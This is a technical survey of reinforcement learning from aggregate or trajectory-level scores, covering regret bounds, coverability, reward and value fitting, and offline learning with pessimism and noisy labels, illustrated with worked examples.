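
An agent that must also learn the transitions faces the same planning problem with segments as with whole episodes. A bonus for a whole segment isn't a sum over steps, and separate bonuses for each step can be far too large. With no reward bonus, the plan may not be optimistic enough for the agent to explore.

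Liu and colleagues solve this with a form of Thompson sampling that draws many random versions of the reward weights instead of one. The agent makes a plan for each version, adding a bonus only for uncertainty about transitions, and follows the plan with the highest predicted value. In each draw, there is at least a 12 per cent chance that the best policy's predicted value is at or above its true value, so a modest number of draws will almost certainly include one where it is. For 20,000 episodes and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the formula for the number of draws gives 116.

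For sums, the main term in the regret is then d^2.5 H²√K if r_max is treated as a constant, and it still doesn't depend on m. For labels, the part of the regret that comes from learning rewards still has the exponential factor, and learning the transitions adds only a polynomial term.

### When the learner can't see its path

Zhuo and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the learner sees only the total score. The learner submits a complete policy that responds to each state as it arises, but never finds out which states those were. A head office might be in this position if it sent pricing rules to a shop and heard only the day's takings.

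Each step has S possible states, and an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. Treating each of the A^(SH) policies as a separate slot machine gives regret of about A^(SH/2) √K over K episodes. The explore-then-refine algorithm of Zhuo and colleagues (who write k for the number of states and T for the number of episodes) has a bound of roughly (SA)^H √K, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 states and 10 actions, each extra step multiplies this bound by 1,000, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the slot-machine method. With only two states per step, the slot-machine method has the better bound.

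The algorithm keeps a list of plausible actions for every state at every step, and works in rounds with a target error ε:

1. It starts with the last step. For each state and each plausible action there, it builds a test policy that takes random plausible actions in all earlier steps, the tested action in that state, and the best actions found so far in any later steps.
2. It runs each test policy for 12 log K/ε² episodes and averages the totals.
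3. For each state, it records the action with the highest average and removes actions that fall too far behind. The permitted gap at step h is (H − h + 1)(SA)^(H−h) × ε.
4. It moves back one step and repeats the process until it reaches the first.
5. It halves ε and starts a new round, which needs four times as many episodes per test.

This works because two test policies for the same state differ in only one action, so their average totals differ by the probability of reaching that state times the difference in value between the two actions. Suppose the learner has to work out what the delivery robot should do with a flat battery in round 2. After a random choice in round 1, the battery is flat a quarter of the time. In that state, recharging is worth 1 more than going fast, so the two averages differ by 0.25. The learner can detect this difference without observing the battery.

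Learning can take exponentially many episodes because random actions may rarely reach the states that matter. With A actions to choose from at each of H steps, a state that the best policy always visits at the last step may come up only once in A^(H−1) episodes, which is once in a billion for 10 actions and 10 steps. The effect of that state's action on the average score shrinks in the same proportion.

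### Easier problems with an order

Learning is easier if the states have an order and the agent can only stay at its level or move down. For example, a seller with a few identical items offers a price to each of H customers in turn, and the state is the remaining stock, which never rises. Zhuo and colleagues also assume that the learner knows which actions are more likely to keep the level unchanged, which for the seller are the higher prices.

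The learner then explores mostly with the action most likely to keep its level, and picks a random one only with probability S/(2H). Staying at a level adds little to the regret, so the exponent depends on the number of levels instead of the number of steps. The main factor in the regret is (2eH²A/S)^S. With 20 customers, 5 prices and 2 items, this is about 30 million, compared with 10²⁰ for the general algorithm. The regret must grow exponentially with the number of levels, because the learner may have to find the right moments to move down and the right action at each one.

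Zhuo and colleagues tested both algorithms on a similar task, choosing up to 2, 3 or 4 items from 15 or 20 random offers. For comparison, they also ran UCBVI, which was given every state and reward. Over 2 million episodes, UCBVI had the lowest regret, followed by the ordered algorithm and then the general one. With 20 offers, UCBVI took about 6 to 12 times as long to run because it had to plan before every episode. Both hidden-step algorithms learned far faster than their regret bounds guarantee, since both bounds exceed the largest possible regret over 2 million episodes.

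### What seeing the path is worth

Zhuo and colleagues prove that, for general problems, regret must grow like A^(H/2) √K even with two states per step. Their example is another combination lock. The agent starts on track, and one unknown action at each step keeps it there. Any other action sends it off track for the rest of the episode. The agent succeeds exactly half the time unless it gets every step right, which makes success slightly more likely.

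If the steps are hidden, every combination is a separate slot machine. With 10 actions and 10 steps there are 10 billion of them, and the worst-case regret keeps growing in proportion to K until the learner has played about that many episodes. (The upper bound leaves a large gap. Its main factor is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, compared with 10⁵ in the lower bound.)

If the agent can see its path, it notices immediately when it takes a wrong action. After at most 81 failed attempts, it knows the first nine actions and only has to choose among ten options for the last. Its regret from then on is about √(10K).

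The lock gives a reward only at the last step, so the total reveals the reward at every step. Learning is exponentially hard only because the states are hidden. Seeing the states along the path therefore makes learning from one total per episode workable, provided that those states record the progress that matters.

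## Exploring large state spaces with outcome scores

Seeing the path helps an agent only if it recognises states it has visited before. A robot whose state is a camera image may never see the same state twice, since even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Regret bounds that grow with the number of states are then useless. The best such bound for noisy totals, √(SAH³K), drops below the largest possible regret, HK, only after SAH episodes, which is about 10³³ with 10 actions and 100 steps. The UCBVI-TS bound needs more than 10¹³³ episodes to drop below HK.

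In a large state space, an agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. The theory therefore gives it a function class, a set of candidate formulas for how rewards and values depend on the state and action. The bounds then depend on the size of the function class and a measure of how many really different situations the agent's policies can reach, instead of the number of states.

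### Linear features

The simplest case is the linear Markov decision process, in which each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d known features. The average reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θ_h, and the probability of moving to state s′ is φ(s, a)·ψ_h(s′), where θ_h and ψ_h are unknown. The average value of the next state after taking action a in state s is therefore also linear in φ(s, a), whatever values the agent assigns to the next states. This lets the agent store the values of all actions at a given step as d weights, however many states there are.

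*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends learning with total-score feedback from tabular to linear MDPs. Its main algorithm, RE-LSVI, joins the d features from each of the H steps into one list of dH numbers and uses least squares to predict the total score from that list, much as Efroni and colleagues did with visit counts. It also estimates the transitions by regression and adds a standard per-step bonus for uncertainty about them.

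RE-LSVI explores the rewards by planning with several randomly perturbed versions of the reward weights and following the most promising plan. Liu, Wang and colleagues later used this technique for scored segments.

The regression's estimates of the transition probabilities may be negative or sum to more than 1, so predicted values can grow exponentially as the agent plans backwards. With per-step rewards, the usual remedy is to limit predicted values to between 0 and H. When only totals are observed, these limits can distort the predicted total. Suppose the data show only that two steps earn 1 between them. A noisy version of the rewards might give 6 to one step and −5 to the other, which adds up correctly, but raising the −5 to 0 would change the total to 6. RE-LSVI therefore uses much wider limits, symmetrical around zero.

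The regret bound is about √(d⁵H⁷K) when each step earns at most 1. With 10 features and 100 steps, this drops below HK after 10¹⁵ episodes. That is far too many to be practical, but the number is the same for 100 states as for 10³⁰. However, if the features are a full table, so that d = SA, the bound is larger than the one for UCBVI-TS by a factor of A√S.

Cassel and colleagues also give REPO, the first policy-optimisation algorithm for total scores, even for tabular problems. After about √K episodes of pure exploration, it runs several policy optimisers side by side, each with its own random noise. For each episode, it picks one at random, favouring those with higher predicted values so far. It can't always use the most promising one, as RE-LSVI does, because each optimiser changes its policy gradually and only performs well over a whole sequence of episodes. REPO's regret bound is √(d⁵H⁹K),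 which is H times larger than RE-LSVI's. For losses that change from episode to episode, the polynomial-time algorithm of Liu and colleagues has a regret bound larger than RE-LSVI's by a factor of d^2.5 H.

### Coverability

Few real problems have features that make the transitions exactly linear. A more general approach allows any function class, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. The bounds depend on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

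But a small function class doesn't make exploration easy. Suppose a corridor has a billion doors, with a prize behind one of them. If the class has one function for each possible location, the natural logarithm of its size is only about 21, yet the agent may have to open nearly every door.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty by coverability. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π visits a state-action pair at step h, and let μ_h be a fixed probability distribution over pairs for that step. Then

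C_cov = the minimum over μ₁, …, μ_H of the largest ratio d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where the largest ratio is over all candidate policies, steps and pairs. If C_cov is small, a single well-chosen dataset could cover everything that any of the policies does.

The best μ_h gives each pair a weight proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. The largest ratio at that step is then the sum of those highest probabilities, and coverability is the largest such sum over all steps. For the delivery robot, the probabilities are:

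| Round | Full, fast | Full, slow | Flat, fast | Flat, slow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

The robot is most likely to have a flat battery in round 3 if it goes fast twice, which leaves the battery flat 75 per cent of the time. The problem's coverability is therefore 3.5, slightly below the general upper limit of SA, which is 4 here.

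Suppose the robot has no battery indicator, only a camera. A full battery produces one of a million random images, and a flat battery produces one of another million. There are now 4 million state-action pairs, but coverability is still 3.5, because the probabilities of the full-battery images add up to the probability of a full battery. Xie and colleagues give the similar example of a video game, where a small number of underlying states produce a huge number of screens. Coverability is also small in linear Markov decision processes, where it is at most dA under the usual scaling of the features.

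With per-step rewards, low coverability is enough for efficient exploration. Xie and colleagues prove this for an existing optimistic algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every candidate value function that roughly fits the data and follows the one that predicts the highest return. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, GOLF's regret is about H√(C_cov K) times the square root of the logarithm of the class size, which corresponds to about C_cov H²/ε² episodes times that logarithm. GOLF doesn't require the ideal distribution μ as input. Roughly, each policy that reaches unfamiliar pairs makes them familiar, and low coverability limits how often this can happen.

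### Learning rewards and values together

Chen and colleagues show that outcome scores are almost as good as per-step rewards when coverability is low. Their algorithm uses a class of candidate value functions and a class of candidate reward functions, and evaluates the candidates with two losses.

The reward-fitting loss compares predicted totals with observed ones. For a candidate reward function R, it adds up, over all past episodes,

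(R₁(s₁, a₁) + … + R_H(s_H, a_H) − r)²,

where r is the score of the episode.

The Bellman loss checks whether a candidate value function f is consistent with R. The value of an action should equal its reward plus the value of the next state, so the learner adds up

(f_h(s_h, a_h) − R_h(s_h, a_h) − max f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a′))²

over all steps and episodes, where the maximum is over the next action, a′. This sum isn't yet a fair test, because it penalises luck. If an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with even odds, its true value is 0.5, which differs from the observed outcome by 0.5 every time. A false f that values both next states at 0.5 would have no mismatch at this step. The learner therefore subtracts the smallest sum it could get by replacing f_h with a function from a third class, the comparator class. This reduces the loss of the true f to about zero. The false f also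 scores zero at this step, but the data will contradict it at the next one.

The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses the pair (f, R) that maximises λf₁(s₁) minus both losses. Here f₁(s₁) is the value that f promises at the start of an episode, and λ controls how much this promise counts compared with fitting the data.
2. It takes π to be the policy that always chooses the action with the highest value under f.
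3. It runs H episodes. In the hth, it follows π for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which can be as simple as always taking the same action.
4. It adds these H trajectories and their scores to its data.

At the end, it picks one of its policies π at random.

### Why the agent switches policies

The switching solves a coverage problem. Coverability is defined for single state-action pairs, but a total score applies to a whole trajectory, and there are usually far too many trajectories to cover. In the example with 100 left-or-right choices, the coverability of pairs is 2, while for whole trajectories it is 2¹⁰⁰. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantees of some earlier algorithms for learning from preferences depend on the trajectory version.

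Suppose a candidate reward function is wrong by D_h at step h. Let B_h(s) be the total error that the reference policy would collect, on average, from state s at step h onwards. If the agent switches after step h, the expected error in the predicted total, given its path up to the switch, is

D₁ + … + D_h + B_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).

If it switches one step earlier, the expected error is D₁ + … + D_{h−1} + B_h(s_h). The difference between them is

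D_h(s_h, a_h) + B_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − B_h(s_h),

which depends on only one step. If the candidate predicts totals well in both kinds of episode, this difference must be small. When we add up the differences over a whole episode, the B terms cancel (B₁ and B_{H+1} count as zero), which leaves the error in the total. So the learner can control its errors step by step, where coverability applies, and still get accurate totals for new policies.

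This also takes care of the ambiguity in totals. If a candidate merely shifts a constant amount of reward from one step to another, all the differences are exactly zero, as they should be for a harmless error. Chen and colleagues adapted the argument from the analysis of fixed datasets by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

### The guarantee and its conditions

The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about C_cov H³/ε² episodes, times the logarithm of the size of the classes. This is about H times as many as GOLF needs, because the algorithm matches GOLF's C_cov H²/ε² rounds but takes H episodes per round due to the switching. With a coverability of 20, 10 steps, 10 parameters and an ε of 0.1, it needs about 20 million episodes instead of 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller.

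The guarantee needs two conditions on the classes, realisability and completeness. Realisability means that they contain the true reward function and the true value function. Completeness means that, for every pair of candidate reward and value functions, the comparator class contains the result of planning one step backwards from them. This completeness condition is more demanding than the one for GOLF, which involves only the true rewards.

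The classes can be approximate, but they have to be very accurate. If their functions are wrong by up to e, the learned policy's expected score may fall by about a further √C_cov H²e, even with the best choice of λ. In the same example, an error of 0.001 could lower the score by a further 0.45, when the maximum score for an episode is 1.

The optimisation in step 1 is also hard to carry out because it is a maximisation that contains a minimisation over the comparator class. No efficient method exists for function classes in general. In a linear Markov decision process, the theorem gives about d²AH³/ε² episodes, compared with d⁵H⁵/ε² for RE-LSVI in the same units, but RE-LSVI runs in polynomial time.

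### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

Chen and colleagues give a small example in which a simpler approach never finds the best policy. That approach fits a reward function to the totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs GOLF as usual.

Each episode has two steps, with one state in each. The action in step 1 makes no difference, and in step 2 the agent chooses between left and right. The learner considers two reward functions:

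| | Step 1 | Step 2, left | Step 2, right | Total, left | Total, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both sets of rewards predict a total of 0.39 for going right, so as long as the agent goes right, collecting more data cannot distinguish them. If the regression produces the false rewards, going right looks like the better choice.

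The learner also has four candidate value functions. The last column shows how badly each one fits an episode in which the agent went right, if the learner treats the false rewards as true.

| Value function | Start | Step 2, left | Step 2, right | Squared mismatch per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (true) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Q₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Q₃ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
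| Q₄ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 |

GOLF begins with Q₃, which has the highest predicted value, so the agent goes right. From then on, the false rewards count against Q₁ and Q₂ at least as heavily as against Q₃, so GOLF can never reject Q₃ while keeping Q₁ or Q₂. When it rejects Q₃, only Q₄ is left, and the agent still goes right under Q₄. The agent therefore loses 0.01 in every episode. The proof assumes that the regression always breaks the tie in favour of the false rewards, but the tie remains however many episodes the agent runs.

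Optimising the rewards and values together solves the problem. The true rewards with Q₁ and the false rewards with Q₄ both fit the same data perfectly, but the first pair gives a value of 0.40 and the second only 0.39. Q₃ fits neither reward function, so its value of 0.59 stops mattering once there is enough data. The learner then chooses the true rewards and Q₁, goes left and receives 0.40. When several reward functions fit the data equally well, an optimistic learner acts on the one that gives the highest value, and the resulting data would show if that function were false.

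### A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions

If each action always leads to the same next state, a value function can predict total scores by itself. The reward of a step is then exactly the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the predicted total is

[f₁(s₁, a₁) − f₂(s₂)] + [f₂(s₂, a₂) − f₃(s₃)] + … + f_H(s_H, a_H),

where f_h(s) is the value of the best action in s. In other words, the agent should receive what f promised for its first action, minus whatever it gave up later by not taking the best actions.

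The learner chooses the f that maximises λf₁(s₁) minus the squared errors of these predictions. It then runs one episode with the corresponding policy, without any switching. In the two-step example, Q₁ predicts 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39 for an episode where the agent goes right. Q₄ also predicts 0.39, while Q₂ predicts 0.19 and Q₃ predicts 0.59. The data soon rule out Q₂ and Q₃, and the optimism term λf₁(s₁) favours Q₁ over Q₄.

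This method drops the completeness assumption and the reward and comparator classes. It needs only a class that contains the true value function, and its optimisation is an ordinary maximisation. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses a loss of this form to train language models. The method needs about C_cov H⁴/ε² times the logarithm of the class size in episodes, which is H times the bound for the main algorithm. If the starting state varies, C_cov is an average over starting states. The method wouldn't work with random transitions, because luck would make even the true value function predict the wrong totals.

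Coverability can be high even when transitions are deterministic. If the starting state is also fixed, then for each reachable state-action pair there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, so coverability equals the largest number of pairs the agent can reach at any one step. This number can be small if many paths lead to the same states, but in text generation it grows exponentially with length because each distinct prefix is a separate state.

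Chen and colleagues also extend their main algorithm to pairwise preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The extension has the same dependence on C_cov, H and ε, but its constant grows exponentially with the steepness of the preference curve.

### An exponential gap in two steps

When coverability is high, an agent with only outcome scores can need exponentially more episodes than one with per-step rewards. Chen and colleagues prove this for episodes of just two steps, with known transitions.

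The rewards in their example are generalised linear functions, which apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of d features. The agent chooses from N directions, which are vectors of length 1 in d-dimensional space. The similarity (inner product) of any two directions is at most 2/3. At least 1.5^(d/2) directions can satisfy this limit, which is about 25,000 when d = 50 and 640 million when d = 100.

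One of these directions, v, is a secret target. In step 1 the agent picks a direction x, which becomes its state in step 2, where its action has no effect. If z is the similarity between x and v, the average rewards are

step 1: [1 + z + max(z − 2/3, 0)] / 3

step 2: [1 − z] / 3.

The term max(z − 2/3, 0) is a ReLU, a function common in neural networks that is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. When we add the two rewards, z cancels and only the ReLU is left:

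total: [2 + max(z − 2/3, 0)] / 3.

| Similarity to the target, z | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

An agent that sees only the total is playing a bandit problem whose payoff is a ReLU. Every wrong direction earns the same, so a wrong guess gives no hint of where the target is. The agent has to try the directions one at a time, and it must find the target to get within 0.1 of the best value, so it needs at least e^(cd) episodes for some constant c. The formal example uses a pass-or-fail score, which adds noise, but even with exact totals the agent would have to search through about half the directions on average.

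An agent that sees both rewards can ignore the first. The second gives it a noisy measurement of z in every episode, and z is linear in the unknown numbers that make up v. The agent can learn these numbers by testing different directions, even if none of them is close to the target. Standard algorithms for linear bandits need about d²/ε² episodes. With d = 200 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 million episodes, while an agent that sees only the total has to search through at least 4 × 10¹⁷ directions.

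### When adding rewards destroys their structure

Much of the theory for per-step rewards relies on the eluder dimension of a function class. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of options where the learner can fit all the earlier options and still be badly wrong about the next. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, explain that it stays small for generalised linear functions if the slope of the link function is never close to zero. They also prove that it can grow exponentially with the input dimension d for a ReLU. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that this can happen even in a neural network with a single neuron.

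In the example, the step-1 reward rises with a slope of 1/3 below the threshold and 2/3 above it, while the step-2 reward falls with a slope of 1/3 throughout. Each reward would be easy to learn separately, but their slopes cancel below the threshold, which makes their sum very hard to learn.

This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability in the example grows exponentially with d. The agent can pick any of the N directions with certainty in step 1, so the highest probability for each is 1, and these add up to N. Coverability is therefore at least 1.5^(d/2), which makes the bound of C_cov H³/ε² exponential in d. The coverability bound for GOLF would be exponential too. The agent with per-step rewards learns quickly only because it can exploit the form of the reward function, which is lost when the rewards are added up.

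Linear rewards don't have this problem. If the reward at every step is linear in known features, the total is too. This is why RE-LSVI can learn from totals with a regret bound that doesn't depend on the number of actions. If we removed the ReLU from the example, both rewards would be linear and every direction would earn a total of 2/3, so the agent would have no better direction to find.

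## Learning from a fixed record of scored episodes

A hospital has records of past treatments and of which patients recovered, but it can't try random treatments to see what happens. Similarly, in offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy from past episodes without running new ones. Here it has n episodes, each with its trajectory and one final score. Because the agent can't explore, how well it can learn depends on whether the record contains informative episodes.

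### What the record covers

Concentrability measures how well the record covers a policy π. If the logging policy is the one that produced the record, then

C(π) = the largest ratio d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^log(s, a), over all steps and state-action pairs,

where the numerator is the probability that π visits the pair at step h and the denominator is the same probability for the logging policy. Coverability describes the best dataset anyone could collect for a problem, whereas concentrability describes the dataset the agent actually has.

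Suppose the delivery robot's record comes from shifts in which it flipped a coin each round to choose between fast and slow. Under the best policy (fast, slow, fast), the robot recharges a flat battery in round 2 in half of its shifts, but it does so in only an eighth of the recorded shifts. The ratio is 4, and no other pair has a larger one, so C = 4 for the best policy.

We could also compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. The best policy has two possible trajectories, and each makes up half of that policy's shifts and a sixteenth of the record, so the ratio is 8. As with coverability, the two measures can differ exponentially. They are equal if the state includes the whole history, because the last state then identifies the trajectory.

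### Pessimism

Optimism is a bad strategy for an agent that can't test its estimates. An action that appears only twice in the record, with good results both times, may look like the best one available, and the agent can't try it again to check whether those results were luck. Offline algorithms often use pessimism instead. They work out the lowest value that each policy could plausibly have, given the record, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

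Suppose the record implies that the robot's best policy is worth between 2.2 and 2.4, and that a rarely tried policy is worth between 1 and 2.9. A pessimistic algorithm compares the lower bounds and picks the best policy, whereas an optimistic one would pick the rarely tried policy. The pessimistic algorithm would switch only to a policy worth at least 2.2, so its loss is no larger than its uncertainty about the best policy. The record therefore only has to cover that one policy well. Without pessimism, the record generally has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, which raises the relevant concentrability for the robot from 4 to 4.8.

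### Filling in the missing rewards

Jia and colleagues show that an agent can convert a record of total scores into one with per-step rewards:

1. It splits the record into two halves.
2. In the first half, it finds the candidate reward function whose predicted totals are closest to the actual scores, by least squares.
3. It uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
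4. It runs any offline algorithm for per-step rewards on the result.

Fitting the rewards first did not work for the exploring agent that always went right, but a record with enough left turns would rule out the false rewards.

The theorem assumes that totals lie between 0 and 1, that the record gives them exactly, and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted rewards then predict the value of every policy π to within about

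√(H³ × C(π) × log(N/δ) / n).

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about H³C/ε² episodes, times the logarithmic factor. The bound depends on the concentrability of individual state-action pairs, even though each score covers a whole trajectory. This is consistent with the exponential gap that Chen and colleagues prove for exploring agents, because a record with low concentrability would already include the direction those agents have to search for.

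In this simple form, the method needs a record that covers all policies. A pessimistic version keeps every model of the transitions and rewards that fits the record almost as well as the best-fitting one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Its error bound has the same form, but uses the concentrability of the best policy alone.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. Those factors can still matter a lot in practice, since H³ is a million when H = 100.

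### Why covering the steps is enough

This approach could fail if a new policy follows trajectories that the record doesn't contain. Least squares makes the predicted totals accurate for trajectories like those in the record, but errors at different steps that cancel out in those trajectories could add up in new ones.

The Markov property prevents this. Among the logged episodes that pass through a particular state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it. If the fitted rewards were 0.1 too high before the state in some episodes and 0.1 too low in others, the later errors couldn't cancel both, and many totals would be wrong. So if the totals are nearly right, the error built up on the way to a common state s must be close to some fixed number, g(s), and the error after it must be close to −g(s).

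The error of a single step is then about g(next state) − g(current state). These differences cancel along any path through common states, even a new path that joins pieces of different episodes.

The argument fails for steps where the errors aren't stable in this way, but such steps must be rare in the record, and a new policy takes them at most C times as often. Adding up their probabilities over the episode gives one factor of H. The small discrepancies at the remaining steps can add up to H times the size of one, which gives H² after squaring. The result is the change of trajectory measure lemma. If f is the error in an episode's total, then

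average of f² under π ≤ constant × H³ × C(π) × average of f² in the record.

The constant in the proof is 7,425.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* simplifies the proof and improves the dependence on H. It shows that the square of the average error under π is at most H × C(π) × the average of f² in the record. This bound is enough for comparing policies, because a policy's value is an average. One way to derive the bound is to treat the errors as rewards. Let Q_h be the error that the logging policy would still collect after a given action at step h, and let A_h be Q_h minus its average over the logging policy's actions in that state.

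1. By the value difference lemma, the average error under π is the sum of H averages, those of Q₁, A₂, …, A_H.
2. The square of a sum of H numbers is at most H times the sum of their squares. Each square is at most C(π) times the average square of the same quantity in the record.
3. In the record, these H quantities are uncorrelated with each other and with the luck of the transitions, which makes up the rest of the error. Their average squares therefore add up to at most the average of f².

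Using this version in the theorem above reduces the H³ to H. With 100 steps, a concentrability of 2, a logarithmic factor of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the number of episodes falls from 2 billion to 200,000, ignoring constants.

### Step rewards from rollouts

The second result of Jia and colleagues is for a learner that knows the transitions and can run new episodes from any point. The learner estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy μ to the end of the episode, by averaging the final scores of rollouts that do this. Developers of language models use estimates like this to turn final outcomes into step rewards.

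The learner could use Q itself as the step reward, or the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of following μ from s. The advantage is a safe choice because the best policy for these artificial rewards is also the best for the real ones. By the value difference lemma, a policy's total advantage is on average its true value minus the value of μ, which doesn't depend on the policy being evaluated.

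Using Q can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose an agent first chooses between states b and c, and this choice earns no reward. In b its two actions earn 1 and 0, and in c they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to b and always takes the worse action in the second step.

| Path | True total | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
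| c, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to c and loses 1/3. This happens because the Q-value of the first step already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn in c, and the second step adds the reward in c again.

If the estimated advantages have a mean squared error of e, the resulting policy loses at most 2H√(Ce), plus any error in planning. Here C compares all policies with the distribution of states and actions on which the learner measured e. (The published theorem has e outside the square root, which doesn't fit its definition as a squared error.)

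In theory μ can be any policy, but a poor one makes the advantages hard to measure. If a lock has ten steps with ten options each, a random policy that gets the first step right opens it only once in a billion rollouts. The first step's advantage is so small that the learner would need billions of rollouts to detect it.

### The price of one noisy label

The theorem about filling in rewards assumes exact totals. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, allow noisy ones. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and the label for an episode can be any random number between 0 and H whose average is the true total. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a policy that picks actions at random and repeats two steps:

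1. It chooses a reward function r and a value function f by minimising the sum of three terms. One is the amount by which f rates the current policy above the logged actions. The others are the Bellman loss and the reward-fitting loss from Chen and colleagues' online algorithm, both multiplied by a constant.
2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

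At the end, OPAC picks one of its policies at random. The first term makes it pessimistic. Among the explanations that fit the record about equally well, OPAC uses the one least favourable to its current policy, whereas the online algorithm uses the most favourable one.

OPAC finds a policy within ε of the best after about H⁴C/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and C is the concentrability of the best policy. For 100 steps, a concentrability of 2 and an ε of 5 out of a possible 100, this comes to 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reward class must contain the true rewards, and the value class must satisfy realisability and completeness conditions like those for the online algorithm.

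Ren and Xie also extend OPAC to records in which a grader compared pairs of episodes. They say the bound is the same up to constants of the preference model, but one of these constants grows exponentially with H if the grader's sensitivity to each unit of reward stays fixed. If an extra unit of reward raises the log-odds of winning a comparison by 0.1, the constant multiplies the number of episodes by about 4.4 million when H = 100.

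### Where the extra factor of H comes from

Ren and Xie prove that some problems need on the order of H⁴/ε² labelled episodes, even with a concentrability of 2. A known lower bound for learning from per-step rewards is of order H³/ε², so they attribute the extra factor of H to having only one label per episode.

Their hard problem is essentially the earlier left-or-right example with an all-or-nothing grader. At each step, one action earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2. The logging policy picks actions at random. Each episode's label is either H or 0, drawn so that its average equals the episode's total reward.

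Choosing the wrong action at one step lowers the total by Δ, so it lowers the chance of a high label by Δ/H. The label is roughly a fair coin flip, so n episodes are enough to detect a change in that chance only if the change is larger than about 1/√n. If Δ is about H/√n, the agent can't reliably tell which action is better at any step. It then chooses wrongly at a constant fraction of steps and loses about Δ each time, or about H²/√n in total. Setting this equal to ε gives n of order H⁴/ε².

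The extra factor of H in this problem comes from the noise in the label, although Ren and Xie attribute it to compressing H rewards into one label. If the noise were independent at each step, about H³/ε² episodes would be enough, the same as the per-step benchmark. So the lower bound applies to graders whose errors can be as large as the whole score. It doesn't show that a sum of independently noisy rewards is harder to learn from than the rewards themselves.

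The per-step benchmark also comes from different problems, whose transitions are hard to learn. On the same problem, learning from the all-or-nothing label is worse than learning from per-step rewards by a factor of H².

The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to. OPAC's bound omits the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The hard problem needs exponentially many candidates in H, so this logarithm is of order H. Including it raises the upper bound for that problem to at least H⁵/ε², which leaves a gap of a factor of H.

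### When every step must succeed

The outcome of many tasks isn't the sum of their step rewards. For example, a proof with one invalid step is invalid, however good the other steps are. In what Ren and Xie call the all-success objective, each step earns a reward of 1 or 0, and the episode's score is the product of these rewards, so it is 1 only if every step succeeds.

Take a chain of three steps where the right actions are left, right, right, and suppose the record contains three episodes:

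| Logged actions | Step rewards | Sum | All-success label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, right, left | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right, right | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

With per-step rewards, any one of these episodes reveals the answer, because a reward of 0 means the other action was right. The three sums together also determine the answer. The three all-success labels rule out only the three combinations in the record, leaving five of the eight.

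The proof that this takes exponentially many episodes compares two possible answers, such as left-right-right and right-left-left. If the logged actions are random, the record looks the same under both answers unless it contains one of these two combinations. With two logged episodes, the chance that it does is at most 2 × 2/8, or a half. If it contains neither, the agent can't tell which answer is correct. Whatever it does, for at least one of the answers there is a step where it takes the right action at most half the time, so it succeeds in at most half of its episodes.

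For H steps and n episodes, the same argument shows that for some answer the agent's expected success rate falls short of the best by at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

The shortfall is at least 1/8 until n exceeds 2^(H−2), which is about 262,000 episodes for 20 steps and 281 trillion for 50.

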